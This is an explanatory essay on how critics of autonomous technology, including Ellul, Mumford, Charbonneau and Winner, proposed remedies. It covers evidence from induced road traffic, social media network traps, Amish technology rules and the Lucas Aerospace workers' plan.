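# Remedies proposed by critics of autonomous technology and how they fared

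## What were these critics trying to remedy?

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technology develops according to its own requirements and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. Novelists, poets and scientists had voiced versions of it since the early nineteenth century. From the 1930s on, social critics used it to explain what was wrong with industrial society, and several proposed remedies. The main figures are Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines; Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian; Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest turned social critic; E. F. Schumacher, a German-born British economist; and Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who collected earlier versions of the thesis and tried to work out how much of it was true.

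None of these critics thought that machines have wills. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) used the image of a car with somebody at the wheel, but whose driver often does not relate to it as people expect a user to relate to a tool. People expect a simple sequence in which a person wants something, chooses a means, uses it, and judges the result by the original wish. Winner thought this sequence was the exception in large technical systems. Most people take part at only one point, usually as buyers of the finished product, and have no part in setting the goal or choosing the design.

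The critics gave three accounts of what goes wrong with technology. The first concerns how it grows, the second who controls it, and the third what people come to want from it. A city rebuilt around the car illustrates all three.

### A city rebuilt around the car

Ellul wrote about the growth of "technique", which he defined as all the methods that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for their time, in any activity. This included methods of organisation and persuasion as well as machines. His book *La Technique* received almost no attention in France in 1954 but gained a readership ten years later in English, as *The Technological Society*. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul gave technique seven characteristics. One was self-augmentation, meaning that technical advances build on each other and multiply at a growing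 rate, and the number of technicians grows with them. Another was autonomy, meaning that technique follows its own laws and is not subject to outside moral judgement.

In Winner's account, every device needs certain conditions to work, so anyone who wants the device must also supply those conditions, and then whatever those conditions require. A car is of little use without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Each of these needs materials, labour and land, and each gives more people a reason to own a car. Thousands of people do this work, each for ordinary reasons, and Winner insisted that there is nothing mysterious about the process, which he called the technological imperative.

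Economists have measured one cycle of this loop for roads. In a 2011 paper summarised by the magazine Emerging Europe, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner estimated that when an American city adds 10 per cent more lane-kilometres, its motorists drive about 10 per cent more. Traffic on each kilometre of lane therefore returns to roughly its original level. Congestion returns too, and with it the case for widening the road again. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports the same near one-for-one relation in Europe and Japan.

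The standard example is Houston's Katy Freeway, which links the city to its western suburbs and has 23 lanes after a widening that cost 2.8 billion dollars. By 2014 evening commute times along it had risen 55 per cent, and a 2024 study by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute ranked the stretch the most congested in the state. Houston's population was growing fast in those years, so the freeway's record proves little by itself, and the elasticity estimates across many cities are much better evidence. People presumably valued the additional trips, so the extra traffic does not mean that the new lanes were worthless. In a review for Britain's Department for Transport, Phil Goodwin, a professor of transport policy, found that new capacity benefits road users but also tends to generate traffic that erodes those benefits, according to Highways News' *DfT review finds new roads generate more traffic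 undermining congestion benefits*. An official committee had drawn attention to the problem more than thirty years earlier.

This is a self-feeding process in one sector, and its size is known. Ellul made a much broader claim that covered law, schooling, propaganda and economic planning as well as machines, and no comparable measurement supports it.

Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, located the authority of modern technology in the system itself, where "there is no visible presence who issues commands". Nobody orders a resident of Houston to own a car, for example. Mumford thought this absence of a commander set modern technology apart from the great centralised systems of the ancient world, where subjects knew they were obeying a king. In his view, managers and scientists are also part of the modern system. They identify its good with their own and feel bound to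 extend it.

In a city built around cars, a supermarket moves to the ring road because its customers drive, and then more of them drive because it has moved. An engineer recommends another lane because the traffic count is high, and the council approves it because voters are stuck in traffic. Each has a sound reason, and no one person could resolve a resident's complaint by changing their mind. Winner's political conclusion was that one should ask what governs a technological society instead of who governs it. *Reframing Technocracy*, an essay about his book on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes the passage at length.

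Mumford also argued that people put up with this because they benefit from it, not because anyone fooled them. He called the arrangement a "magnificent bribe". Modern systems, he wrote, provide goods such as food, housing, medical care and swift transportation on a scale that earlier rulers never attempted. In return, people must ask for nothing the system does not provide, and must take what it does provide in the quantities the system requires. A car owner in a sprawling city can reach more places in a day than a rich man could in 1850, but an ordinary household there often cannot afford a normal life without a car.

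Winner contributed the idea of reverse adaptation, which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People start with a general wish, such as the wish to move about. Once cars are the available means, they want to own a car, then need everything that keeps cars running, and lose sight of the original wish. Methods of measurement have a similar effect, because they capture some things and miss others. Winner's example was the computer-scored college entrance test, which could not assess writing. Teachers told an official of the testing body that schools would stop valuing writing if the test left it out. Similarly, a highway department that counts vehicles per hour can identify a slow road, but it has no count of the people who can no longer walk to the shops.

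Winner applied the same idea to organisations. A company or agency that has invested enormous sums in a network cannot easily tolerate customers or legislators who are free to change their minds about what the network is for. So it tries to manage them by buying up its suppliers and outlets, fixing prices and quantities in long contracts, and lobbying over the laws meant to regulate it. Its managers end up planning the purposes that should have guided the system.

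This is the most awkward of the three claims for anyone seeking a remedy. If a network has already shaped what people want, consulting them is not a neutral check on it. Commuters who depend on the Katy Freeway, for example, may sensibly ask for a twenty-fourth lane.

### Who chose the car?

The standard objection is that people and firms made every one of these choices. Households bought the cars, companies sold them, and officials signed the contracts for the roads. Winner quotes the maxim that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Even some sympathetic readers thought Ellul had lost sight of this. At a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara, where Ellul's ideas were a main subject of dispute, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's paper but complained that it "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

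Two critics added that the idea of autonomous technology does political harm. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, held that men may be captives, "but only of other men". He thought talk of runaway weapons draws attention away from the officials who decide to build them and makes it harder to do anything about those decisions. The historian Leo Marx argued similarly that the word "technology" hides relations between people behind what looks like an independent force. Winner accepted much of this criticism. He called his own approach one-sided and granted that the idea had sometimes been associated with fascism.

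He replies, as the other critics do in substance, that the choices are real but that people make them under conditions no individual can change. The economist Alfred Kahn gave an example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, in New York State. It was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way into town in all weathers. Travellers went by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train on bad days. The railway could not cover its costs this way, and in May 1959 it ended the service, which dismayed the people who had been avoiding it. Each traveller had decided only about single trips, none of which could determine whether the line survived, and nobody had ever asked them whether Ithaca should have trains. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions. His evidence that travellers would have paid enough to keep the service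 was mostly his own introspection, so the case explains the mechanism better than it proves the loss.

Ithaca's loss of passenger trains was part of a national decline. A railway executive cited by American Heritage estimated that the number of intercity passenger trains in the United States fell from 11,000 in 1946 to 1,300 in 1964, and by August 1967 there were fewer than 900. At least two states had none. Travellers who chose to drive there in 1967 were still making a choice, but earlier travellers had unintentionally left them fewer options.

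Winner's best evidence comes from the Skolts, a Sámi people in northern Finland who lived by herding reindeer. In the 1960s they chose to adopt the snowmobile to make herding faster, and it did. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto recorded that the close winter contact between herders and animals then ended, the reindeer became half wild, and their numbers fell, possibly because mechanised round-ups put pregnant females under strain. Families that could not afford machines and fuel sold their reindeer and gave up herding. Within a few years, a fairly equal society had become an unequal one. Pelto acknowledges that individual skill and temperament also played a part, but no one had chosen these consequences.

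Melman's point partly survives, because people did set many of the conditions. In the 1930s American legislators forced electric utilities out of the public transport business, which removed a large source of subsidy for it, and later legislators funded highways. Winner concedes that a relative few make choices that bind the many. So the reply to Melman holds for individual commuters and shopkeepers, and probably for most mayors, but it is much weaker for legislatures or for commuters who act together. Winner could answer that these groups will also want what suits the network, because they already depend on it. The attempted remedies are some of the best evidence of how often that is true.

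Ellul also left room for such attempts. Many readers take his tone for fatalism, but he denied that he was a determinist. The Frailest Thing points out that he thought ancient Greece and medieval Europe had restrained technique, and that particular events had led to its present dominance, including the break-up of the local and family groups that once stood between the individual and the wider society.

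### Six remedies and four tests

Six remedies came out of this line of thought, and they differ first in who has to act. Under Ellul's ethic of non-power, individuals choose not to do things they could do. Mumford wanted to revive what he called democratic technics, small-scale production that the people in the workshop or on the farm actively direct. Illich wanted whole communities to favour convivial tools, which people can use freely for purposes they choose without coming to depend on the tools or their managers. Schumacher's appropriate technology needs engineers and development agencies to design and pay for equipment that is cheap, small and easy to maintain locally. Winner, who found the earlier remedies inadequate, proposed epistemological Luddism, in which users deliberately disconnect a technology for a time to learn what it does to them. In participatory technology assessment,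 lay citizens question experts and write recommendations on a new technology, and a parliament or government has to take notice of them.

A proposal of this kind can inspire many people and still leave the problem unchanged. Four questions help determine what each proposal achieved.

- Was the remedy tried? Some of these ideas found people willing to live or work by them, while others hardly left the page. Practice by people other than the author is what counts.
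- Did it do what it promised? The fair standard is the promise that its own advocates made. A workshop that set out to give its members control over their work has not failed because car ownership went on rising.
- Did it last? Experiments often run on a founder's energy, a grant or a moment of public alarm, and some stop when these run out.
- Did it shift control over a technology that people already depended on? This is the hardest of the four, and it is the one that bears directly on the diagnosis. A town that turns down a motorway before anyone has built a house beside it has a far easier decision than Houston, where homes, jobs and shops already assume the road. A bicycle workshop there could run for forty years, keep every promise it made, and leave the Katy Freeway exactly as wide as before.

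## What can people achieve by refusing a technology?

Ellul's remedy needs no law, budget or organisation, and a person can start immediately. He called it non-power. Power is the capacity to do something, powerlessness is the lack of that capacity, and non-power is having the capacity and choosing not to use it. A Houston household that cannot afford a car is powerless, while one that could buy a car and decides against it practises non-power. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, traces the idea to Ellul's reading of the Gospels, in which Jesus could summon legions of angels at his arrest and does not. Ellul held that people should not do everything they can, even to save their own lives.

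Ellul opposed the maxim that whatever can be done technically will be done, which he and others called Gabor's law after the physicist Dennis Gabor. People who accept it have little reason to ask whether something should be done, because somebody will do it anyway. Ellul thought that this attitude constrained people more than the machines did. They had come to revere technique, and served it while believing that they were its masters. "It is not technique which subjugates us," he wrote, "but the sacred transferred onto technique." When people refuse a technology, even in a small way, they treat technique as an ordinary means again.

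He did not ask anyone to live without technique, and Rognon's examples are modest. A driver can go more slowly than the car allows. An employee can decline to compete for promotion, and a teacher can have pupils cooperate instead of compete. People who develop technologies can leave an innovation alone while its effects are uncertain.

The last example is much harder than the others because Gabor's law concerns what somebody, somewhere, will do. A driver can keep one car to a moderate speed, but a laboratory that declines to build a device doesn't stop another laboratory from building it. Anyone can stop believing in Gabor's law on their own, but making it false for a particular technology requires everyone able to build that technology to hold back.

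### A refusal that does not have to succeed

The usual objection to personal refusal is that it changes nothing. Ellul agreed that non-power was inefficient and based his defence of it on this. Someone who defends a refusal by its results is applying technique's own standard, efficiency, and will have to abandon the refusal once another method gets better results. He thought this had happened to non-violence. Campaigners cited Gandhi to prove that non-violence defeats an opponent, and so made it one more technique, though "a soft one to be sure". When it stopped working, a violent wing took over the movement. He concluded that a refusal breaks with technique only if a person would keep it up without any result, because it is "good, just and true".

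This argument works against someone who cares only about success, but much less well against others. A parent who keeps phones out of a child's bedroom hopes the child will sleep better, and would presumably reconsider if the child slept worse. That parent pays attention to results without making efficiency the highest value. Ellul also broke his own rule. He wrote elsewhere that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which is a claim about results. Perhaps he expected non-power to do good but thought that people who practised it for that reason would give up too early. If so, his argument depends on a prediction about how people behave, but many non-violent movements have lost campaigns without turning to violence.

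In *Presence in the Modern World* (1948), Ellul argued that a revolution to liberate people would need mass support and therefore propaganda, which destroys whatever freedom people still have. He thought communism and fascism had both failed in this way. Forty years later, in a passage quoted in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023), he called the anarchist struggle essential and an anarchist society impossible. He wanted people to resist without expecting to win and without building the kind of organisation that usually wins.

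Ellul's ethic of non-power includes non-violence, though he allowed that a person who holds to it might commit an accidental act of violence. The ethic rules out the violent conclusions that Theodore Kaczynski drew from Ellul's work. Kaczynski, an admirer of Ellul, killed three people in the United States with bombs between 1978 and 1995.

Ellul therefore promised people only some freedom of judgement towards technique, not control over it. His own early attempt to live by such an ethic is the natural place to see what that freedom meant in practice.

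### The Bordeaux group

In the 1930s Ellul and his school friend Bernard Charbonneau, a teacher of history and geography, led a small circle in Bordeaux. It belonged to personalism, a French movement that wanted to rebuild society around the individual person. According to Rollison's *Ellul and Personalism*, the movement's branches were critical of liberal society, opposed both communism and fascism, and favoured local politics on a human scale. They also expected members to begin the revolution by changing how they themselves lived.

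Charbonneau and his friend Ellul took non-conformism further than declining to join a party. Charbonneau held that nationalists, fascists, communists and liberals "all share the same religion of production and industrial organization", so choosing among them would not change daily life. In 1935 the two drafted a manifesto of 83 points calling for an "ascetic civilization", opposed to both poverty and wealth. Roy suggests in *Ecological Personalism* that the manifesto may be among the first Western appeals to restrain economic growth for the sake of the quality of life.

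The practice was mostly camping. Charbonneau and Ellul took intellectuals and students into the Pyrenees or the Landes, a region of pine forest south of Bordeaux, to live roughly for a while and discuss what was wrong with society. Charbonneau believed that contact with weather and hard ground helped people resist the conditioning of mass society. The group also ran local press clubs, whose members criticized the clichés of the time, and it bought a printing press around 1934. Charbonneau's main essay of the period, on the feeling for nature as a revolutionary force, appeared in 1937 in a newsletter with a circulation of eighty.

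For some years the circle was attached to *Esprit*, the Catholic thinker Emmanuel Mounier's Paris review, but it left in 1937 or 1938. Ellul later complained that Mounier put thinking and publishing ahead of action and treated the Bordeaux group as less important than Paris. Teaching posts and then the war separated the two friends.

Ellul and Charbonneau held a last series of camps in the mid-1950s, mostly for Ellul's students. Charbonneau then wanted to spread a set of theses against technocracy through the universities, but Ellul had placed his hopes in the Reformed Church. Twenty years later Ellul was more open to a permanent college for criticizing industrial development, but by then both men thought they were too old to start one.

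So other people did practise the remedy, in small numbers and for a few years at a time, and they depended heavily on two organisers. Their ideas lasted longest. Rollison finds most of the themes of Ellul's later books already in his few personalist articles, and a handful of disciples carried on the work. Roy goes further and traces the Green movement to this circle. Roy's claim seems too strong, given how few readers the essay had, although Charbonneau did become a respected voice among French ecologists in the 1970s.

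Charbonneau's refusal of an academic career also deprived him of much of his chance to persuade others. He had passed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination that opened the way to such a career, but took a job at a small teachers' college so that he could live in the country. Ellul, a professor and a prominent Protestant, had institutional support when he looked for publishers and readers. Charbonneau had none and circulated many of his books as home-made copies. He finished *L'État*, his large study of the state, in 1949, but it did not find a proper publisher until 1987.

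### The Aquitaine coast

Charbonneau and Ellul's most practical campaign was against tourist development on the Aquitaine coast, beside the forests where they had once camped. In 1967 the French government created an interministerial mission, MIACA, to develop the coast for tourism. Charbonneau chaired the committee that opposed it from 1973 to 1977, with Ellul's help. According to *The Ecological Praxis of Bernard Charbonneau*, a history based on unpublished papers from the campaign, he argued that the mission professed ecological concern while pursuing growth at all costs, and that Paris was colonising a region that post-war modernisation had so far spared. He was defending the local society that already existed and had no model community to offer in place of the mission's plans.

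This was non-power on a larger scale, since the campaigners wanted the state to choose not to build resorts even though it could. It was also a far easier case than Houston's, because much of the coast was still open.

Even so, the committee did not stop the mission. AUDAP's *Première politique d'aménagement touristique du littoral aquitain* dates this first development policy to 1967–1988, so it outlasted Charbonneau's chairmanship by eleven years. Tourist development then continued under decentralised government.

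The coast nevertheless remained less built up than many others in France. In a 2006 speech at Arcachon, published by the French Green party (EELV 2006), a Green councillor said that it had withstood pressure on land better than other French coasts. The councillor credited first the state mission and then the persistent resistance of environmental associations, above all SEPANSO.

Some of the restraint came from inside the government before Charbonneau's committee began its work. Charvolin shows in *La naturalisation de la Côte Aquitaine* that the mission's first head, the senior civil servant Philippe Saint-Marc, argued for gentle, ecological development. The coast was also one of the first places where naturalists from a young state conservation service worked. The protests probably strengthened the position of such officials, but it is hard to attribute any particular stretch of undeveloped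 beach to Charbonneau's committee.

Charbonneau concluded from these years that society could change course only very gradually, after many conflicts and compromises with large interests and with public habits such as using the car. He wrote this in a 1980 book on the ecological movement, which the Ellul Forum (2019) quotes at length. He called hope "a feeble help" against so large an adversary and said that people would need faith in the task itself. This is close to Ellul's view of non-power, although Charbonneau was an agnostic and had reached his view partly through campaigning.

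### The price of refusing alone

Someone who gives up a technology still lives among people who use it. Those people's choices can make it harder to go without, as they did for Ithaca residents without cars and Skolt herders without snowmobiles.

Much of what people lose by refusing social media is social, and economists have tried to quantify that loss. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a model with two kinds of user. "Instigators" join early for visibility and status. "Resistors" dislike the platform but join once they would lose too much by staying away, much as people go to a party they would rather skip because everyone else is going.

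The best measurements come from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with American college students in the summer of 2023. The researchers first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. To encourage honest answers, they said that a computer would draw an offer at random and that a student chosen for the study would receive it only if it exceeded the student's stated minimum. Students who overstated their minimum therefore risked missing an offer they would have accepted.

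They then described a much larger study, which would go ahead if two thirds of the students at a university signed up. In one version, the researchers would ask every participant to deactivate in return for payment, and each would decide separately. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants, themselves included, and could give up money to have everyone's account deactivated. Active users' average answers were as follows.

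| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | 55 dollars | 47 dollars |
| Payment wanted when all other participants have been asked to quit | 39 dollars | 37 dollars |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | 24 dollars | 6 dollars |

Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is when using the app while a share X of other students use it, and let u(0, X) be how well off the same student is when staying off it. Both are measured relative to a world in which nobody uses the app, which counts as zero. The payment for quitting alone measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the question about everyone quitting measures u(1, X). A student is trapped when u(1, X) is negative and u(0, X) is even lower, so that using the app is worse than having no app at all, but being left out is worse still.

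For TikTok, the average difference is 55 dollars and the average u(1, X) is −24 dollars, so the average u(0, X) is about −79 dollars. Taken at face value, the app made these students worse off on average, but they still wanted 55 dollars to quit because being left out would have been even worse.

People who had already refused TikTok still felt the effects of its popularity. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that non-users would have paid an average of 65 dollars to have other students' accounts switched off, considerably more than users would. Among people who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 40 per cent for TikTok and 76 per cent for Instagram. The team did not find this trap when they ran the experiment with map and navigation apps, which people mostly use on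 their own. Only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without such apps.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have needed about 10 dollars to accept a general shutdown, and only 46 per cent of users would have paid for one, so the negative average came from a minority with strong feelings. Even for TikTok, 60 per cent of users would have paid to switch everyone off for four weeks, a much smaller step than abolition, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

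The sample was also selective. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined were probably more attached to their accounts. The large study never happened, because the researchers did not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Participants in the Instagram survey had put the chance of reaching that share at about 45 per cent, so most probably did not treat the question as purely hypothetical.

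The middle row of the table is discouraging for anyone hoping to organise a joint refusal. The researchers had told students to expect 90 per cent compliance, yet about 70 per cent of users still wanted to be paid to join in. Many apparently liked the idea of staying on the app while others were away. A simple agreement to leave together would therefore tend to lose members, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that coordination alone would end the trap. Leaving can also move the activity elsewhere. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report that when more than 800 Chicago students jointly limited their use of both apps for two weeks, they spent most of the time saved on other social apps, though the study had no randomised control group.

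Governments can address this problem by making it easier to stay off a platform, and the 2026 brief recommends restricting design features that make non-users feel left out. A group can also address it by adopting a rule that binds all its members at once, as the Amish do.

### How an Amish district decides

The Amish are a Christian people, descended from Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists, who baptise only those old enough to choose. They travel by horse and buggy but do not reject modern technology as a whole, though outsiders often suppose they do. Each church district, a congregation whose members worship in one another's homes, judges devices one at a time. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 3,285 districts in North America, each generally made up of 20 to 40 households. The total population is 421,200, or about 130 people per district, including children.

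Details vary by district, but the community usually judges a new device only after a member, often someone with a business to run, has started using it and the neighbours have noticed. The district's ordained leaders, who are ordinary members chosen by lot, consider whether the device will draw people away from home, bring in outside entertainment, set one family above the rest, or make neighbours depend less on each other. They may watch for months or years before deciding, and they often consult the leaders of nearby districts. If they are uneasy, they can ask the member to put the device away.

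A contested device eventually comes before all the members of an Amish district. Twice a year, shortly before communion, the district holds a council meeting where the leaders review the *Ordnung*, the largely unwritten code of conduct, and any changes they propose. Each baptised man and woman then says whether they agree. The Amish hold that a divided church should not take communion, so serious disagreement can postpone it, which gives everyone a strong reason to settle. A member who later defies the rule first receives visits and a request to confess. Continued defiance can lead to excommunication and shunning, in which other members limit their dealings with that person.

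The outcome is often a compromise that separates use from ownership or keeps a device at a distance. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver. Many keep the telephone out of the house but allow a shared one in a booth at the end of the lane. A workshop may run its tools on compressed air from a diesel engine instead of electricity from the public grid. These arrangements make more sense as attempts to get some of the benefit of a device without rearranging the community around it than as attempts to avoid machinery.

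A shared rule also removes many of the difficulties people face when they refuse a technology alone. In a district without cars, a family can reach its church, its relatives and often its school by buggy, and its children are not the only ones without a phone.

The practice has lasted more than a century and is spreading, at least among the Amish, whose population has grown by 32 per cent since 2017 and doubles about every twenty years. Very few outsiders convert, so almost all of the growth occurs because Amish families are large and at least 85 per cent of their children join the church as young adults.

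These figures do not prove that members are content with the rules on technology. Some probably stay because leaving could mean losing their livelihood and much of their family's company. Elizabethtown College also counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy. A congregation that accepted the car would drop out of the total, so the growth figure cannot show how often whole groups have changed their minds. Families who fall out with their leaders can help found a new settlement, and the college lists church conflict among the reasons for starting one. Such moves may ease disputes that would otherwise split a district.

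Three conditions seem to sustain the practice, and few other communities have them. One is a shared faith. Adults promise at baptism to accept the discipline of the church, which gives the district an authority that a residents' association or a student union lacks. Ellul thought something similar about any ethic of limits. He readily subscribed to the one proposed by the German environmentalist Carl Amery, but said it had "no chance of being born" among people without faith, because they had no positive motive for it. The Amish support his view to some extent, though they also require a degree of conformity that is hard to reconcile with his non-conformism. Young people choose whether to join, but those who do must all follow the same rule.

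Small size also helps. In a group of 130 people, members can see what a device does to families they know, and nobody can keep a forbidden car for long without the others finding out. It also helps to refuse early. Amish districts turned against car ownership in the early twentieth century, before their members' livelihoods depended on it. Smartphones are harder to refuse because a builder may be using one to deal with customers before the district has discussed it.

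The third condition is the economy around them. The Amish sell furniture, food and building work to people who live differently. They also use hospitals, paved roads and manufactured engines that other people provide, and an Amish carpenter who hires a van to reach a building site needs a neighbour who owns one. When choosing where to settle, they look for a suitable local economy and openings for non-farm work, among other things. Their districts have kept real control over what their members depend on, but they have done so inside a society that made the opposite choice.

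## Can production be brought back under the direction of those who do it?

An Amish district can decide how its workshops power their tools because its members own the workshops and have promised to accept the church's discipline. Mumford wanted people to direct production in societies where most are employees and have made no such promise. In his 1964 essay, he based this hope on a history of two kinds of "technics", his word for tools and the way people organise work around them.

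Democratic technics, in which the craftsman or farmer directs the work, relied mainly on human skill and animal energy but could include machines. Mumford thought it was as old as the first tools. It was weak, since no village could build a pyramid or feed a large city, but durable, because it existed in so many places and needed so little in each. Even under harsh rulers, he argued, people kept some freedom in the workshop and the farmyard, and no royal official shaped the textiles of Damascus or the pottery of Athens.

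Authoritarian technics began much later, around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. Mumford called these organisations human machines because they consisted of specialised, replaceable parts. They produced enough food to support cities, but they were unstable. A break in the chain of command could stop the whole system, villages resisted absorption, and about 90 per cent of the population still worked on the land. The system also depended on people, who could disobey, but Mumford believed that automation had removed this weakness.

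Mumford admitted that he relied on interpretations that nobody had yet properly criticised. The history also raises doubts about his claim that democratic technics is durable. If villages outlasted kings because most people grew food and rulers had trouble reaching them, industrial countries had largely lost that protection by 1964. Mumford himself feared that what was left of democratic technics would soon disappear.

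Ancient rulers had used force, whereas modern systems used the "magnificent bribe". Mumford thought the bribe worked so well because these systems had accepted one democratic principle, that everyone should have a share of the goods. He acknowledged that the goods were real and thought a self-regulating economy could make good use of many of them, but he objected that people who accept the system have no further choice. The Amish are a counterexample because they take part of the bribe and refuse the rest, though few other groups can enforce their own rules as they do.

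### What Mumford asked for

Mumford wanted people to accept fewer goods in return for more choice about what they made and how. Authority would move from the large system to individuals and autonomous groups. He favoured variety over standardisation and wanted society to cut the whole system back until it permitted "human alternatives".

His examples were fairly ordinary. People could use their leisure for skilled work that mass production had made unprofitable. Planners could redesign cities for walkers, and hospitals could return the initiative in childbirth to the mother. He thought the do-it-yourself movement had the right slogan but had turned into a way of selling more machines.

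He said little about who would do all this. He addressed people who cared about democratic institutions and wrote mostly about what "we" must do. He named no union, party or law that might bring this about, and said near the end that the subject was too big for a final sentence or two.

Six years later, in *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford put his hope in individual withdrawal. The gates of the technocratic prison would open, he wrote, "as soon as we choose to walk out". In a November 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, a historian who shared many of Mumford's worries complained that he offered no mechanism, only the hope of something like a spontaneous religious conversion of mankind. If the most conscientious scientists gave up science, the reviewer replied, less critical people would do the work instead. Ellul's non-power faces the same difficulty when only some laboratories hold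 back. The reviewer expected the book to help people save redwoods and win other local improvements, but little more.

### The Lucas Aerospace plan

The fullest attempt to act on ideas like those in the 1964 essay began at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of electrical, fuel and control systems for aircraft, where workers were mainly trying to keep their jobs. About half of the company's work was for defence. *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977) reports that the company's workforce fell from 18,000 in 1970 to about 13,000 in 1974, spread over 17 sites. Elliott, a physicist, advised the workers as a volunteer, so his account is well informed but sympathetic to them.

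The employees belonged to thirteen unions, which made it easy for managers to deal with one group at a time. Shop stewards, the representatives whom union members elect in their workplace, responded by forming a "Combine" committee that linked manual workers with technical and office staff across the company.

In November 1974 more than thirty delegates from the Combine met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in the new Labour government, and asked him to nationalise the firm. Benn said he lacked the power. He suggested that they work out what else they could make if defence orders fell, which could include "intermediate" technology, the small-scale kind that Schumacher promoted. He also offered to arrange talks with the company, but the stewards preferred to plan alone first because they feared that joint talks would commit them to the company's idea of profit.

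The Combine wrote to 150 organisations and people in the environmental and alternative technology movements, and only three sent anything useful. It then asked its own members what each plant could do and what its workers thought it should make, using a questionnaire that Thorne describes in *Shaping digital futures in work and society*. Project teams at the sites developed the suggestions, and the Combine sent the teams technical reviews of fields such as energy, transport and medicine. Some members also consulted local community groups. John Routley, an electrician at the Birmingham plant, recalled that many ideas came from problems workers knew at first hand, such as cold houses and villages without a bus.

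The stewards published the result in January 1976. It contained about 150 products in five volumes of some 200 pages each. They included:

- a hybrid vehicle, in which a petrol engine ran at constant speed to charge batteries that powered an electric motor
- a light vehicle with rubber wheels that could travel on both roads and railways and climb steeper slopes than a train
- a gas-powered heat pump, which warmed buildings using the same principle as a refrigerator
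- remote-controlled equipment for maintaining undersea oil rigs, so that divers would not have to risk their lives
- the "Hobcart", a simple vehicle for children with spina bifida.

The stewards avoided windmills and solar collectors for single households, which they expected only well-off enthusiasts to buy. They wanted medium-sized systems for housing estates and whole communities.

They also proposed changing how people worked, and this part came closest to Mumford's essay. Shop-floor workers and technical staff would work in the same teams on a much more equal footing, and employees would retrain during slack periods instead of losing their jobs. In later papers, members of the Combine and their academic allies described a computerised lathe that a skilled operator could program. Usually, somebody in an office wrote the program and the operator watched the machine run it.

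The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee did not expect to transform the economy from inside one firm. Its *Corporate Plan* (1976) warned that progress would be minimal while society put profits before people. About half of the plan's products were supposed to make a profit, and Lucas would have remained largely an aerospace company. The stewards also recognised that they could not produce a representative assessment of what the public needed. Later reformers proposed citizens' panels for that task.

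### Why nobody adopted it

The company replied in April 1976 that it would concentrate on aerospace and defence. It argued that civil and military aircraft were socially useful too, and that the way to protect jobs was to make what it made best. It offered to discuss particular ideas at each site. The stewards saw the offer as an attempt to divide them, because they had deliberately chosen products that needed several factories to work together. The company refused to recognise the Combine as a negotiating body.

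The managers had a reasonable case on defence orders. McLoughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (2017) shows that they expected military projects to bring in about 200 million pounds over the next decade. The government planned to shed only about 4 per cent of aerospace jobs by 1980. Many members of the Combine believed that the directors would rather lose profitable products than share the right to choose them. Burnley's handling of the heat pump gives this belief some support. Managers there at first doubted that the pump would sell, although they had signed for a consultants' forecast of a European market worth nearly a billion pounds by 1985. But forecasts for new products are often wrong, and the managers may not have believed this one.

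The national unions were no more helpful. The Trades Union Congress, to which most British unions belonged, encouraged the Combine to approach the company again, then apologised after an affiliated union complained that it had interfered. The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions insisted on handling all contact with ministers. In 1978 it declined to recognise the Combine because the Confederation's constitution made no provision for such committees. Its leaders did not want an unofficial body of left-wing stewards bypassing them in negotiations. They set up a working group that included some stewards, but in their own talks with Lucas they focused on jobs and conventional aerospace orders.

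Benn had meanwhile moved to the Department of Energy, and the ministers who now dealt with the Combine referred it back to the unions. One of them, Les Huckfield, explained why in a paper for Labour colleagues. He thought a large move from military to civil production would take about five years and heavy investment, and he pointed out that new products could destroy jobs at firms already selling to the same customers. This last objection was serious because employees can direct their own work democratically and still put other people out of work.

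Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, reports that in May 1978 an energy minister welcomed the plan and promised to consider any research proposals from Lucas Aerospace. The company had already turned down most of the plan's proposals. The minister was also willing to receive proposals from a research centre that the Combine had helped to found, but the centre could not put a heat pump into production.

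Mumford's picture of a system without a commander fits this episode quite well. Ministers referred the stewards to the unions, which would not recognise them, and the company would not negotiate with them either. Melman's objection to talk of runaway technology also fits, because the stewards knew who was refusing them. Managers were protecting their right to choose products, union officials their right to negotiate, and ministers an export trade in arms worth about 850 million pounds a year.

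### What the stewards achieved

The best example of Lucas employees influencing what their company made came before the plan. In 1975 managers at Hemel Hempstead wanted to stop making ball screws, a precision component, for industrial customers, which would have eliminated 480 jobs. The stewards wrote a 40-page study arguing that the market was growing and that poor marketing was the problem. Employees banned overtime and threatened to keep the plant running themselves. The managers reversed their decision, and nobody lost a job. The workers knew the product, but they could also disrupt the plant, and the study probably would not have been enough on its own.

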